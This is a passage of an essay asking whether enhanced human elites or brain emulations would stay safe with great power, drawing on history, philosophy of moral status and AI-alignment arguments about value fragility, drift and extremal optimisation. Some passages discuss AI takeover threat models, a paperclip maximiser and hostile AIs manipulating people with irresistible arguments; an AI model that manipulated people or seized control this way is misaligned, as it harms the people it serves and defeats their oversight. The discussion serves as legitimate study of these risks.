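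Mamluk rule was often violent, especially for sultans, whom rivals regularly overthrew, but it was not obviously worse than that of other medieval dynasties. The Mamluks stopped the Mongols in Palestine in 1260 and used that victory to justify their rule, with a caliph in Cairo to give it religious authority. So created servants may seize power without producing a catastrophe, although the Mamluks did kill Sultan Turanshah when they took over.

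### Elites that gave up power

Some people have also given up power they could have kept. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in December 1783, when many of his contemporaries would have expected a victorious general to become a king. Earlier that year, some of his unpaid officers had talked of defying Congress, and he had persuaded them not to. In 1796 he declined to seek a third term as president.

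Conscience seems to explain much of this. Washington admired the Roman general Cincinnatus, who returned to his farm after saving the republic, and he cared intensely about his reputation for virtue. But he had less to give up than it might seem. His soldiers wanted to go home, the states had their own militias, and a man who tried to make himself king might well have failed.

Washington gave up power over citizens who could have resisted him, but he kept it for life over the people he enslaved, who could not. He owned more than a hundred people when he died in 1799, and his will freed them only after his wife's death. When Ona Judge escaped from his household in 1796, he spent years trying to get her back. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that powerful people seem kinder when others can see them, although Washington did worry about slavery in private.

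Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is better evidence that elites can act from conscience. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain acted because the Caribbean sugar economy was already declining. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable and the colonies were still growing. Most historians now agree with Drescher on that point. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

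But the elite acted on its conscience only under a great deal of pressure. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures, mostly from people who could not vote, yet it took another fifteen years to abolish the trade. Slavery itself continued in the colonies until the 1830s. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that keeping slavery would be dangerous, and the government then paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to the owners.

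Elites often extended the vote more out of fear than generosity. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he aimed to "prevent the necessity of revolution". The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained why a frightened elite might grant the vote rather than offer money. A promise of higher wages or cheaper bread is easy to break once the unrest has ended. The vote is much harder to take back, so people have more reason to trust that it will last.

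This explanation fits some cases better than others. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a petition with nearly 32,000 signatures, and nobody expected its women to revolt. The bill passed the upper house by only two votes, after two opponents of women's suffrage supported it to embarrass the premier. Principle, organised pressure and petty politics all contributed to the result. Of these, only principle would still influence an elite that had nothing to fear from other people and no use for their votes.

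### Why rulers need other people

Even very powerful rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects lend him the rest. David Hume likewise wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluk soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

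The need for many helpers gives conscience many chances to interfere. Suppose that a massacre requires the cooperation of 20 commanders, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

With 100 commanders, it falls to about 0.6 per cent.

Real rulers do much better than this because they can replace the people who refuse, and because people tend to do what their colleagues do. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion of about 500 men who were ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander, in tears, offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting started, and those who refused suffered no serious punishment, but most of the men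 kept killing.

Leaders can also persuade people to cooperate. Gilbert's *Nuremberg Diary* (1947) records Hermann Göring saying that ordinary people never want war but that leaders can easily persuade them to support it. He said leaders need only tell people that they are under attack and accuse pacifists of putting the country in danger, and he thought this worked equally well in democracies and dictatorships. Göring had an interest in spreading the blame, but a much more intelligent elite might be much better at this kind of persuasion than he was.

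Refusal to cooperate has still stopped some rulers. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They think one reason is that soldiers are more likely to change sides when protesters aren't shooting at them. Hitler officially halted the gassing of disabled patients in August 1941, after a Catholic bishop denounced it in a sermon, though doctors soon resumed the killings by less visible methods.

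This restraint protects some people much better than others. Soldiers hesitate to shoot people they identify with, so rulers have often used strangers. The Mamluks came from the steppe, and many of Leopold's soldiers were young men whom his officers had "freed" from slavery far from the villages they policed. Rulers also have some reason to keep workers and taxpayers alive. Leopold reportedly called cutting off people's hands idiotic, because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. Disabled patients had no such protection, because the Nazis regarded them as a cost.

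A small enhanced elite would be more dangerous the less it needed other people. Two hundred brilliant people could not collect taxes or guard prisons without many helpers. This dependence would restrain them, but the restraint would largely disappear if AI systems did the helpers' work.

### What the cases can prove

The Wannsee conference shows that being human, clever or well educated does not guarantee decent behaviour. One clear counterexample would be enough to refute such a guarantee, and the conference provides several.

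The Congo and Nazi Germany are much weaker evidence about how likely an enhanced elite would be to behave badly, because people discuss them for how horrible they were. A good many finance ministries full of economists with doctorates have run small countries tolerably well for decades, but they don't become the subject of famous books. Leaders of most modern states are also better educated than the people they govern, so educated men will lead atrocities even if education makes atrocities less likely.

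A fairer test would count all governments, as the political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to do for the twentieth century. He found that governments with concentrated power had murdered vastly more of their own people than democracies had. Critics dispute many of his totals, and dictatorship often goes with poverty and war, which also make killing more likely. But the difference is so large that it would probably remain after accounting for these problems. It is considerably better evidence for the worry about unchecked power than for any worry about intelligence.

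No ruler has had absolute power, either. Outsiders helped to end all three of the worst regimes described here: the Allies defeated Germany, Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and foreign campaigners pushed Belgium into taking the Congo from Leopold. An elite that controlled the whole world would face no outsiders, so the historical record may understate the danger. But fear also made some of these regimes more violent. Pol Pot purged Cambodia's east out of fear of Vietnam, and an elite with no rivals might have less reason to kill anyone. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but relying on the second would be risky for people who could not remove their rulers.

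History also has no example of rulers seven standard deviations more intelligent than the average person. Leopold's officers had better rifles than the Congolese, but they were no more intelligent, and the Congolese understood what the officers were doing to them.

Finally, none of this shows that a machine would govern better. Humans have committed every genocide on record, but only humans have governed so far, and some of their governments never committed one.

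## How would enhanced people regard everyone else?

Eugenicists were wrong to treat other people as inferior, but some philosophers have asked whether greatly enhanced people might be right to rank themselves above everyone else. If so, even a perfectly ethical elite could be dangerous, because it might be morally permissible for them to sacrifice ordinary people.

The debate is about moral status. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake, so a dog has some and a rock has none. Most people think humans have more than dogs, and that a firefighter who can save only one should therefore save the human. Philosophers usually say ordinary adults have "full moral status", a term that suggests nothing could rank higher.

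Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so* that raising someone's moral status differs from moral enhancement because it would change how others ought to treat that person, not how that person treats others.

### Do greater abilities bring greater claims?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people would have the same moral status as everyone else. On the account he favours, a person is a being that can act on reasons, answer to others for its conduct and hold them to account. He treats this ability as a threshold, like the voting age. A 60-year-old gets no more votes than an 18-year-old. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we don't rank their lives accordingly. Buchanan therefore thinks that improving a person's reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a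 higher kind of being. He admits that he might be failing to imagine a higher threshold, but he won't be convinced that one is possible until somebody describes it.

On a graded view of moral status, people with greater capacities could have stronger moral claims. In the simplest version, every quick thinker would have a slightly stronger right to life than every slow one, but McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, knows of nobody who believes this. The grades could instead be broad. Agar borrows Thomas Douglas's idea of a weak threshold, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference to status but very large ones might. Similarly, a school that teaches Spanish may put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, everyone alive today could have equal status and some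 future people could still rank above them.

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He notes that most people think killing an innocent person can be permissible if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that killing one is permissible only if it is the only way to save about 1,000 others from being wrongfully killed. If supra-persons also lived much longer than us and could be much happier, McMahan finds it plausible that killing one of us to save 900 of them would be permissible. Killing one of them might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 of us, or even 2,000.

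McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about having more of our existing abilities. But he thinks enough enhancement might produce new ones, just as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements in our animal ancestors' abilities. For example, supra-persons might directly experience someone else's feelings while still reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan says these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that the only important line falls just below us "too congenial to be true". His suspicion is fair, but an enhanced elite should be equally suspicious of a theory that puts another line just below them.

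Ranking beings by ability also raises a difficulty. Some humans have such severe cognitive disabilities that their mental capacities are no higher than a chimpanzee's, yet almost nobody thinks surgeons may kill them for their organs. If so large a gap between them and us doesn't lower their moral status, it is hard to see why the gap between us and supra-persons should lower ours. But anyone who defends ordinary people with this argument has to explain why most of us would let surgeons kill a chimpanzee for its organs, and McMahan thinks nobody has explained this. Peter Singer avoids the problem by giving equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, but most people would then have to treat animals far better than they do.

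Agar is more confident that a higher status is possible. He argues that if it depends on some form of reasoning, we should not expect to be able to describe that reasoning, because anyone who really understood it could do it and would already have the status. Many philosophers recognise three levels of status, held by rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. From these three levels, and because practical reasoning can apparently improve without limit, Agar infers that there are probably more levels above ours. He compares this to expecting intelligent life on other planets, but considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

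Three cases are few, and they do not obviously belong on a single scale. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and people differ from sheep because they can answer for what they do. These two differences are little evidence of whether there will be a third. *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* objects that even if beings of higher status are logically possible, this does little to show that cognitive enhancement would create them. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* sides with Agar and argues that people who base moral status on respect for persons must accept a higher status for the radically enhanced.

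Agar thinks we should defer to cleverer beings on this question, provided they are sincere. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. But those mathematicians gain nothing from his agreement. An elite judging its own status would have a great deal to gain from the answer, and if Yudkowsky is right about how power corrupts sincere people, it could easily be sincere and wrong.

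### Would ordinary people become permissible sacrifices?

Agar argues that it would be wrong even to risk creating post-persons, his term for beings with a status above ours. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would never abuse their power and would treat ordinary people exactly as morality allows, but he worries about what morality would then allow.

Most people accept that in a terrible emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many. Agar's example is killing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If post-persons preferred to sacrifice ordinary people only in such emergencies, we might not lose much, because these emergencies are rare. Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. We do not let scientists perform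 lethal experiments on people, even to find a valuable treatment, but we do let them do so on rhesus monkeys.

People may have this protection because they can reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons arrived, since they would reason as well as before. Or they may have it because nobody ranks above them, in which case they would lose it as soon as somebody did. Agar thinks the second explanation is more likely because other gaps in status seem to permit sacrifice. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help human patients. Scientists use monkeys partly because they are related to us, and post-persons might find us useful for the same reason.

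Agar doubts that post-persons would compensate us for harming us. We would be angry with a doctor who gave an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease to a monkey ahead of a human patient, even if experiments on monkeys had led to the treatment. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he thinks a moderate chance of such serious harm is reason enough not to create them.

The comparison with animals is the weakest part of this argument. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The fair comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality permits. Morality might require people in that world to compensate animals for any harm, so the animals might be no worse off than if people had never existed. McMahan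 adds that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in the pleasure of a meal. If he is right, much of our treatment of animals shows what powerful beings can get away with rather than what higher status permits.

The carrots don't help Agar much either, since a carrot has no interests to sacrifice. His argument therefore rests almost entirely on the gap between animals and people. But our relation to post-persons would differ from monkeys' relation to us, because people, unlike monkeys, can object to an experiment, ask for reasons and keep their side of a bargain. On Buchanan's view, these abilities are what entitle people to protection.

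Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left everyone else worse off. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world of animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse, but many people would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it is far from clear that adding them would be wrong. Post-persons' lives might likewise be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to us, and any post-persons who had started as ordinary people would have gained from the change. Ingmar Persson similarly accused Agar of bias towards ordinary people. Agar replied that justice requires putting the worst off first, and that we would probably be the worst off in a mixed society.

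Douglas may well be right that the benefits could outweigh the harms, but this would be little comfort to people who had to live under the elite without joining it.

An enhanced elite might get priority without proving that it had higher moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either an ordinary human or a cognitively superior one, and who does not know whether the superior one ranks higher. Saving either is fine if the two are equal, but saving the ordinary one is wrong if the enhanced one ranks higher. So, other things being equal, the rescuer can be sure of avoiding a mistake only by saving the enhanced person. This seems reasonable for a single rescue. But a hospital that made it a rule would turn away an ordinary patient whenever an equally sick enhanced one needed the bed. Everyone else would become a second-class citizen merely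 because enhanced people might rank higher, and that harm would mean other things were no longer equal.

### Two kinds of human

The political version of the worry does not depend on anyone's real moral status. The biologist Lee Silver predicted in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that parents would buy genetic advantages for their children, much as they now buy early education, and that governments could not stop them. He expected humans to eventually split into two species or subspecies, which he called the GenRich and the naturals.

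In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) feared that creating a new human species would end in genocide. They thought the new species would probably see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might see this coming and kill the enhanced first. Fear alone could therefore start a war, even if most people on both sides preferred peace. Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty requiring countries to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo that had been cloned or intentionally given an inheritable genetic change.

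The treaty would not prevent every kind of elite, because it would still allow parents to select embryos and adults to get brain implants.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that any society risks one group deciding to enslave or kill another, and that laws and institutions exist to prevent it. He argued that they work even though citizens already differ greatly in strength, health and intelligence. He also doubted that humanity would split in two, and expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the unenhanced. He noted that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. He added that respect is not a fixed quantity, since Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property. *The Case for Enhancing People*, published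 in The New Atlantis, likewise argues that existing institutions will let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace.

Height is an imperfect comparison. Tall people do not go to separate schools, marry mainly one another or inherit most of the money, but families who could afford the best genetic enhancements might do all three.

Whether there would be a continuum depends on how enhancement developed. If intelligence follows a bell curve, about 2,300 of the world's eight billion people are more than five standard deviations above the mean, and only about eight are more than six. If a laboratory produced a thousand children at Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations before milder enhancements became common, there would be almost nobody between them and the rest of the population. Bostrom's prediction would be much more plausible if parents instead raised their children's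 intelligence by a few points each generation.

Bostrom also makes an exception for beings so capable that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He thinks anyone planning to create such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, and he does not rely on institutions in this case. His example is a superintelligent machine, whose programmer should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. So his reassurance covers ordinary inequality but not the "sinister elite" in Vinge's essay.

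### Having a higher status and claiming one

Whether an elite has a higher moral status is a separate question from whether it would act as if it did. No elite now under discussion seems likely to have a higher status. MIRI wants people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann, and nobody thinks von Neumann had a stronger right to life than an ordinary person. On Agar's own account of weak thresholds, differences across the whole existing human range don't affect moral status. McMahan's supra-persons are further above us than we are above chimpanzees, a much larger gap than MIRI has in mind. Machines might eventually go further, and *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* includes artificial intelligence among the things that could one day rank above ordinary adults.

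Claiming a higher status is much easier. Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves because they could not deliberate properly or plan ahead, and later defenders of slavery invented racial theories that made similar claims. They had to exaggerate or make up the differences in ability. An enhanced elite could point to a real difference, and ordinary people might lose the argument even if they were right that it did not matter.

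An enhanced elite might neglect ordinary people without any argument for doing so. Most people who eat pork have no theory about the moral status of pigs and no ill will towards them. They like the taste, and the pigs cannot stop them. In much the same way, an elite could build over ordinary people's farmland because it wanted the space.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* suggests, more hopefully, that beings with better moral reasoning would be more likely than we are to treat others, including us, properly. This could be true, but the ethics professors' stricter moral opinions did not make them behave noticeably better. An enhanced elite could sincerely accept Buchanan's view that all persons are equal and still treat ordinary people badly whenever equality was inconvenient.

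## Does human origin guarantee human values?

Enhanced people who looked down on everyone else would still be human, and some people find this reassuring. On the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that humans come "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. Enhanced people would also have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as other humans. But MIRI thinks a superhuman machine could have utterly alien motives, even if its makers had trained it to sound like a person.

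The best argument for this view starts with how much people have in common without noticing. Almost everyone gets bored, enjoys company, minds being cheated and wants children to be safe. Nobody has written a complete list of such concerns, so an engineer who tried to build them into a machine would probably leave something out. Parents don't need the list, because most children develop these concerns with an ordinary upbringing. Shared emotions also help people understand one another, so we can often guess what would make a brilliant physicist jealous even if we can't follow the physics.

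Ordinary differences in intelligence don't seem to make people colder, which supports MIRI's position up to a point, but human origin doesn't guarantee human values. A psychopath's brain has the same basic layout as anyone else's, so a fairly small difference in a brain can remove much of what makes a person safe to live with.

MIRI's argument is about "modestly smarter humans", and MIRI doesn't claim that human origin would protect people's values no matter how much their minds changed. The enhanced researchers would need to be smart enough to design a trustworthy superintelligence, but they wouldn't have to stay sane while their own minds grew millions of times larger. MIRI also wants the enhancement to be slow and the researchers to be visibly kind before it begins. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a person who became a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

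### Small differences and extreme power

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether a common argument for fearing machines also gives us reason to fear most humans. The argument comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who thinks human values are fragile, in that leaving out just one could ruin the future. For example, a very powerful machine that valued everything people value except variety might work out the best possible experience and make everyone repeat it forever.

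Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people delightful experiences of things that aren't really happening. If Yudkowsky is right, and these friends would still hold those views after careful thought, one of them could be about as bad a ruler of the universe, by Yudkowsky's standards, as a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser is the standard example of a misaligned AI, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

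The argument depends on extreme optimisation. Optimising means looking for the option that ranks highest by some standard and bringing it about. Somebody choosing a holiday might compare a dozen options, but a superintelligence could consider an enormous number of possible futures, including many that no human has imagined. Two standards that rank ordinary options similarly may rank completely different futures highest. AI researchers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

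Suppose that two people, Ana and Ben, score a huge number of possible futures, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose too that the scores are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and the relationship between them is the same along the whole range. Ben's expected score for any option is then 0.9 times Ana's. An option that Ana ranks at the one-in-a-million level is 4.75 standard deviations above her average, so Ben's expected score for it is

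0.9 × 4.75 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations

A score of 4.3 by Ben's standards beats all but about one option in 100,000. He would have chosen something slightly different, but he has little to fear from Ana.

But people who usually agree may still disagree about extreme possibilities. Perhaps Ana cares only about pleasure, while Ben also wants people's friendships and achievements to be real. They mostly agree about the lives people have actually led, because pleasant lives tend to include real friends. But Ana's favourite possible future might be a warehouse full of experience machines. Ben can't infer from their past agreement that he would like it too, and his expected score for it may be no higher than the average for all possible futures. That average could be dreadful, because most ways of arranging matter have nobody in them.

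The dispute is about which of these patterns holds, and everyday experience can't settle it because both patterns look the same for ordinary options. The answer matters a great deal for the comparison with machines. Suppose a machine's scores correlate with Ben's at only 0.3. If the scores are jointly normal, Ben's expected score for the machine's one-in-a-million option is about 1.4, which beats all but about one option in 13. Ana would then be a much better ruler than the machine, though even the machine would improve on the average. If agreement instead breaks down at the extremes for both of them, Ben can expect an average future from either, and Ana's human origin gives him no advantage.

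Human origin matters most if humans would still agree with one another at the extremes but not with machines. Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown this. Humans resemble one another in their genes, brains and upbringing, but people who argue that values are fragile don't usually specify how much similarity would be enough.

Moral theories give some reason to worry, because they often agree about ordinary cases but can diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then head for opposite ends of the map. Almost every theory condemns stealing from the poor. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would both fund a hospital. But with unlimited power,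 classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One defense of human origin is that people's values would converge if they knew more and thought more carefully. Yudkowsky has suggested that even psychopaths share a moral starting point with everyone else if, fully informed, they would choose to be cured. But Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Professional philosophers, who have thought about ethics more than most people, remain split among several rival theories.

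Yudkowsky himself has given a reason to doubt convergence. He argues that an AI reflecting on its goals could end up with almost any goals, because an engineer with false beliefs about steel will eventually see a bridge fall down, but nothing comparable happens to someone with the wrong goals. His colleague Nate Soares adds that the first AI minds will be messy, so their final goals will depend on accidents in how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith notes that human minds are also messy and that people's resolutions of their inner conflicts depend on accidents too.

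The philosopher David Chalmers connects this question to an old disagreement between Hume and Kant. Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, as the orthogonality thesis also implies. Kant thought that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant is right and intelligence brings rationality, sufficiently intelligent machines should also become moral, and human origin would hardly matter. Chalmers leans towards Hume. Convergence on moral values would favour humans over machines only if it depended on something that people share and machines lack, such as sympathy.

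The best reply to Carlsmith may be an appeal to sympathy. One of his readers suggested that people's values could remain compatible at the extremes if each person partly wants others to get what they want. Suppose Ana, who cares only about pleasure in her own life, also wants Ben to have the life he would choose. Her favourite future won't put him in the warehouse, however many futures she considers. Another reader imagined people who care only about having plenty of tasty food for themselves. They could still agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. Ben doesn't need to be in charge, as long as whoever is in charge takes his wishes into account.

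Most people have some concern for what others want, and nobody had to program it into them. But that concern would have to last once people gained enormous power, and the evidence on how power affects people is not very reassuring. Engineers could also try to give a machine the same concern, so human origin would be an advantage, but not necessarily a unique one.

A different reply is that people differ more in their theories than in their conduct. Someone may say that endless repeated bliss would be ideal and still get bored of a favourite song, much as some ethics professors ate the meat they condemned. If people usually follow their shared instincts over their theories, Carlsmith's friends may be less dangerous than their philosophy suggests. But the Khmer Rouge's leaders acted on their theory once they had the power.

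Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do much better than a paperclip maximiser. He argues that the premises, taken strictly, lead to an absurd conclusion. If any small difference in values is disastrous, then a person should trust nobody else, and not even themselves tomorrow, since something as minor as reading a book could slightly change their values by then.

He thinks the trouble comes largely from imagining a dictator of the universe at all. People with different values already live together, partly because none of them has that much power. One reader made a similar point about population growth. Every birth adds someone whose values differ from ours, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, because we gain so much from other people's work and inventions. A second reader replied that this works only because most people have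 some integrity, and that a mostly ruthless population would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith also accepts that dividing power is not enough if everyone who holds it is indifferent to you.

The problem could also arise with modest enhancement. MIRI's researchers would not rearrange galaxies themselves, but MIRI wants them to eventually build a machine that could. Somebody would have to decide what the machine should aim for, and any small difference between the researchers' values and everyone else's could then become very large. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed aiming such a machine at what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. This would help only if those wishes were reasonably consistent and the researchers chose this aim over their own.

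### Values in unfamiliar conditions

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, compares human values to a trained AI system. Such systems often fail when their inputs are unlike their training examples, a problem called distributional shift. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night. Dai sees no reason to think human values are any different. If people gained great power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might "give essentially random answers".

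If power corrupts people for the evolutionary reasons Yudkowsky gave, their misconduct should be fairly predictable. On Dai's account, even someone with no desire for power could do terrible things because their life hadn't prepared them for the decisions they faced.

AI systems are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai worries that a helpful AI could accidentally produce the equivalent for humans. While trying to find out what a person most wants, it might come up with something like a video game but far more addictive, or with a moral argument that is wrong but irresistible. Hostile AIs could do this on purpose, and Dai thinks they would have the advantage, because an attacker can easily check whether the victim has changed their mind, while it is hard to teach a defender to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Rulers could protect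 themselves by refusing to talk to anyone, but then they couldn't learn from other people.

Dai calls weaknesses like these "human safety problems" and thinks AI designers shouldn't start by assuming that the humans in charge are safe. One reader thought Dai trusted reflection too much, arguing that reflection is dangerous and that instinct keeps it in check. On this view, someone may construct a theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling that this is wrong will stop them.

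Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to have feelings, few people would have reliable instincts about whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first helps if nobody intends to resume it, or whether it matters that an identical copy is running on another computer. Leaving every such game running is not safe either, because the computers might do far more good in some other use. Dai's later suggestion that instinct and reflection should check each other seems sensible, but somebody who suddenly gained enormous power would be relying on both in conditions where neither had been tested much.

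One of Dai's proposals would give the final say to idealised humans, such as emulations living in a familiar and supportive virtual world who meet new things only when they are ready. Another participant objected that people learn some things only by going through them. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, defended waterboarding as an interrogation method but quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. Dai answered that idealised humans could choose to have such experiences once they had worked out how to do so safely. An elite running a real country would have much less control over the pace of new experiences.

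People's values also depend on upbringing, which might work less well on enhanced children. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a post on human intelligence amplification, argues that enhancement would reduce the danger from AI. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why enhancement might increase it, although its author doesn't believe all of them. One is that parents and teachers aren't used to such clever children, so they might find it harder to teach them values, give them suitable company or notice when they were lying.

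The same post suggests that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser, because developers can most easily improve what they can measure, and IQ is easier to measure than wisdom. It compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control. The analogy probably exaggerates the danger, since exceptionally gifted children already grow up among ordinary adults, mostly without harming anyone. But the post is about gains of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, so these worries apply even to enhancement that MIRI might consider modest.

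### Value drift

People who kept enhancing themselves would also face the problem of value drift, a change in someone's values over time that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. A man who becomes more patient after nursing his mother may have changed as he had hoped to, which would not be drift. Repeated enhancement is riskier because each treatment alters the mind that will judge whether the next one is a good idea.

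Suppose that a person's values after each treatment have a correlation of 0.99 with their values just before it, and that the changes are random. After 100 treatments, the correlation with the original values is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Each version could look back at the previous one and honestly report that hardly anything had changed. Yet if the final version chose a one-in-a-million future, the original person's expected score for it would be only about 1.7, even assuming the scores are jointly normal. The changes might also not be random. If every treatment pushed the person's values in the same direction, for instance towards caring less about slower minds, about eleven treatments would reduce the correlation to zero.

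It would therefore be safer to compare each version of the person with the original than with the previous one. This is difficult for a biological person, whose original self no longer exists. Diaries and unenhanced friends could help, but a greatly enhanced person might dismiss both as naive. Stopping after one or two treatments avoids most of the problem, which is another reason it matters that MIRI's claim is about modest enhancement.

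Stopping may not be easy. Chalmers points out that even minds that want to preserve their values may sometimes put something else first. In a crisis, for example, they might need to create a more powerful successor before they have time to get its values exactly right. An elite with rivals might often face such a crisis.

### Would emulations stay human?

Whole brain emulation would be a much harder test of whether human origin guarantees human values, because someone with access to the computer could copy, speed up and edit the person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulation could still be a safer path to powerful AI: emulations and ordinary people could understand one another, and emulations should inherit human motives. It adds that these motives may include aggression and a desire for power. It also cites a workshop that ranked emulation as potentially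 neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

Chalmers likewise expects emulations to share the basic values of the people they came from, including their faults, which he thinks we at least understand well. But the same basic values can lead to different conduct in new circumstances. An emulation with an ordinary wish to survive might put the interests of emulations ahead of those of biological people. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon said that emulations "have our values" and illustrated the drawback of this with a picture of marching soldiers.

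All this assumes that the emulation is accurate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says scientists will probably never be able to record the activity of a living human brain cell by cell, for physical and ethical reasons, so models of it have to rely heavily on animal studies. Developers might use machine learning to fill the gaps. The resulting emulation could behave just like the original person for half a minute and then gradually become less like them, because its learning rules would not be those of a human brain. It would be only partly human in origin, even with a human name and memories.

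The emulation might also need a body. Brains exchange signals with the rest of the body, and some researchers think a faithful emulation would have to include a detailed simulation of the original body. Others think the brain could adapt to any reasonable substitute. If the first group is right, an emulated person with a crude virtual body might lose learned abilities or even become mentally unstable, which would be alarming in someone with great power.

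Emulations could grow apart from ordinary people because they think faster, even if their values began as perfect copies of human ones. Salamon imagines a country that gets emulations four years before its rivals and runs them a thousand times faster than a human brain. Its emulated researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make advanced AI safe. But if an ordinary person took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like nearly 17 hours to the emulation that asked it. Emulations would probably spend almost all their time with one another, and it isn't clear how much they would still care about ordinary people after a few centuries.

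Copying emulated people would change the population even if nobody's values changed. *Whole brain emulation*, a set of notes drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's work, describes emulations applying for jobs and making a new copy of themselves for each job they get. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, selected by the market for their productivity. He expected them to remain recognisably human because brains are too complicated to redesign easily. But a population of workaholics would not have the same values as humanity as a whole, even if all of its members were human.

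Salamon warned that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Most edits would probably do damage, but developers could try different edits on thousands of copies, keep the version that worked best and delete the rest. Because they would be selecting for performance, and nobody understands brains very well, they could easily change a person's values without meaning to.

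Competition could then spread the change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent of emulations accept an edit that makes them work harder and care less about other people, and that their numbers grow 5 per cent faster each week than everyone else's. They would make up half the population after about 94 weeks, even if no other emulation's values changed.

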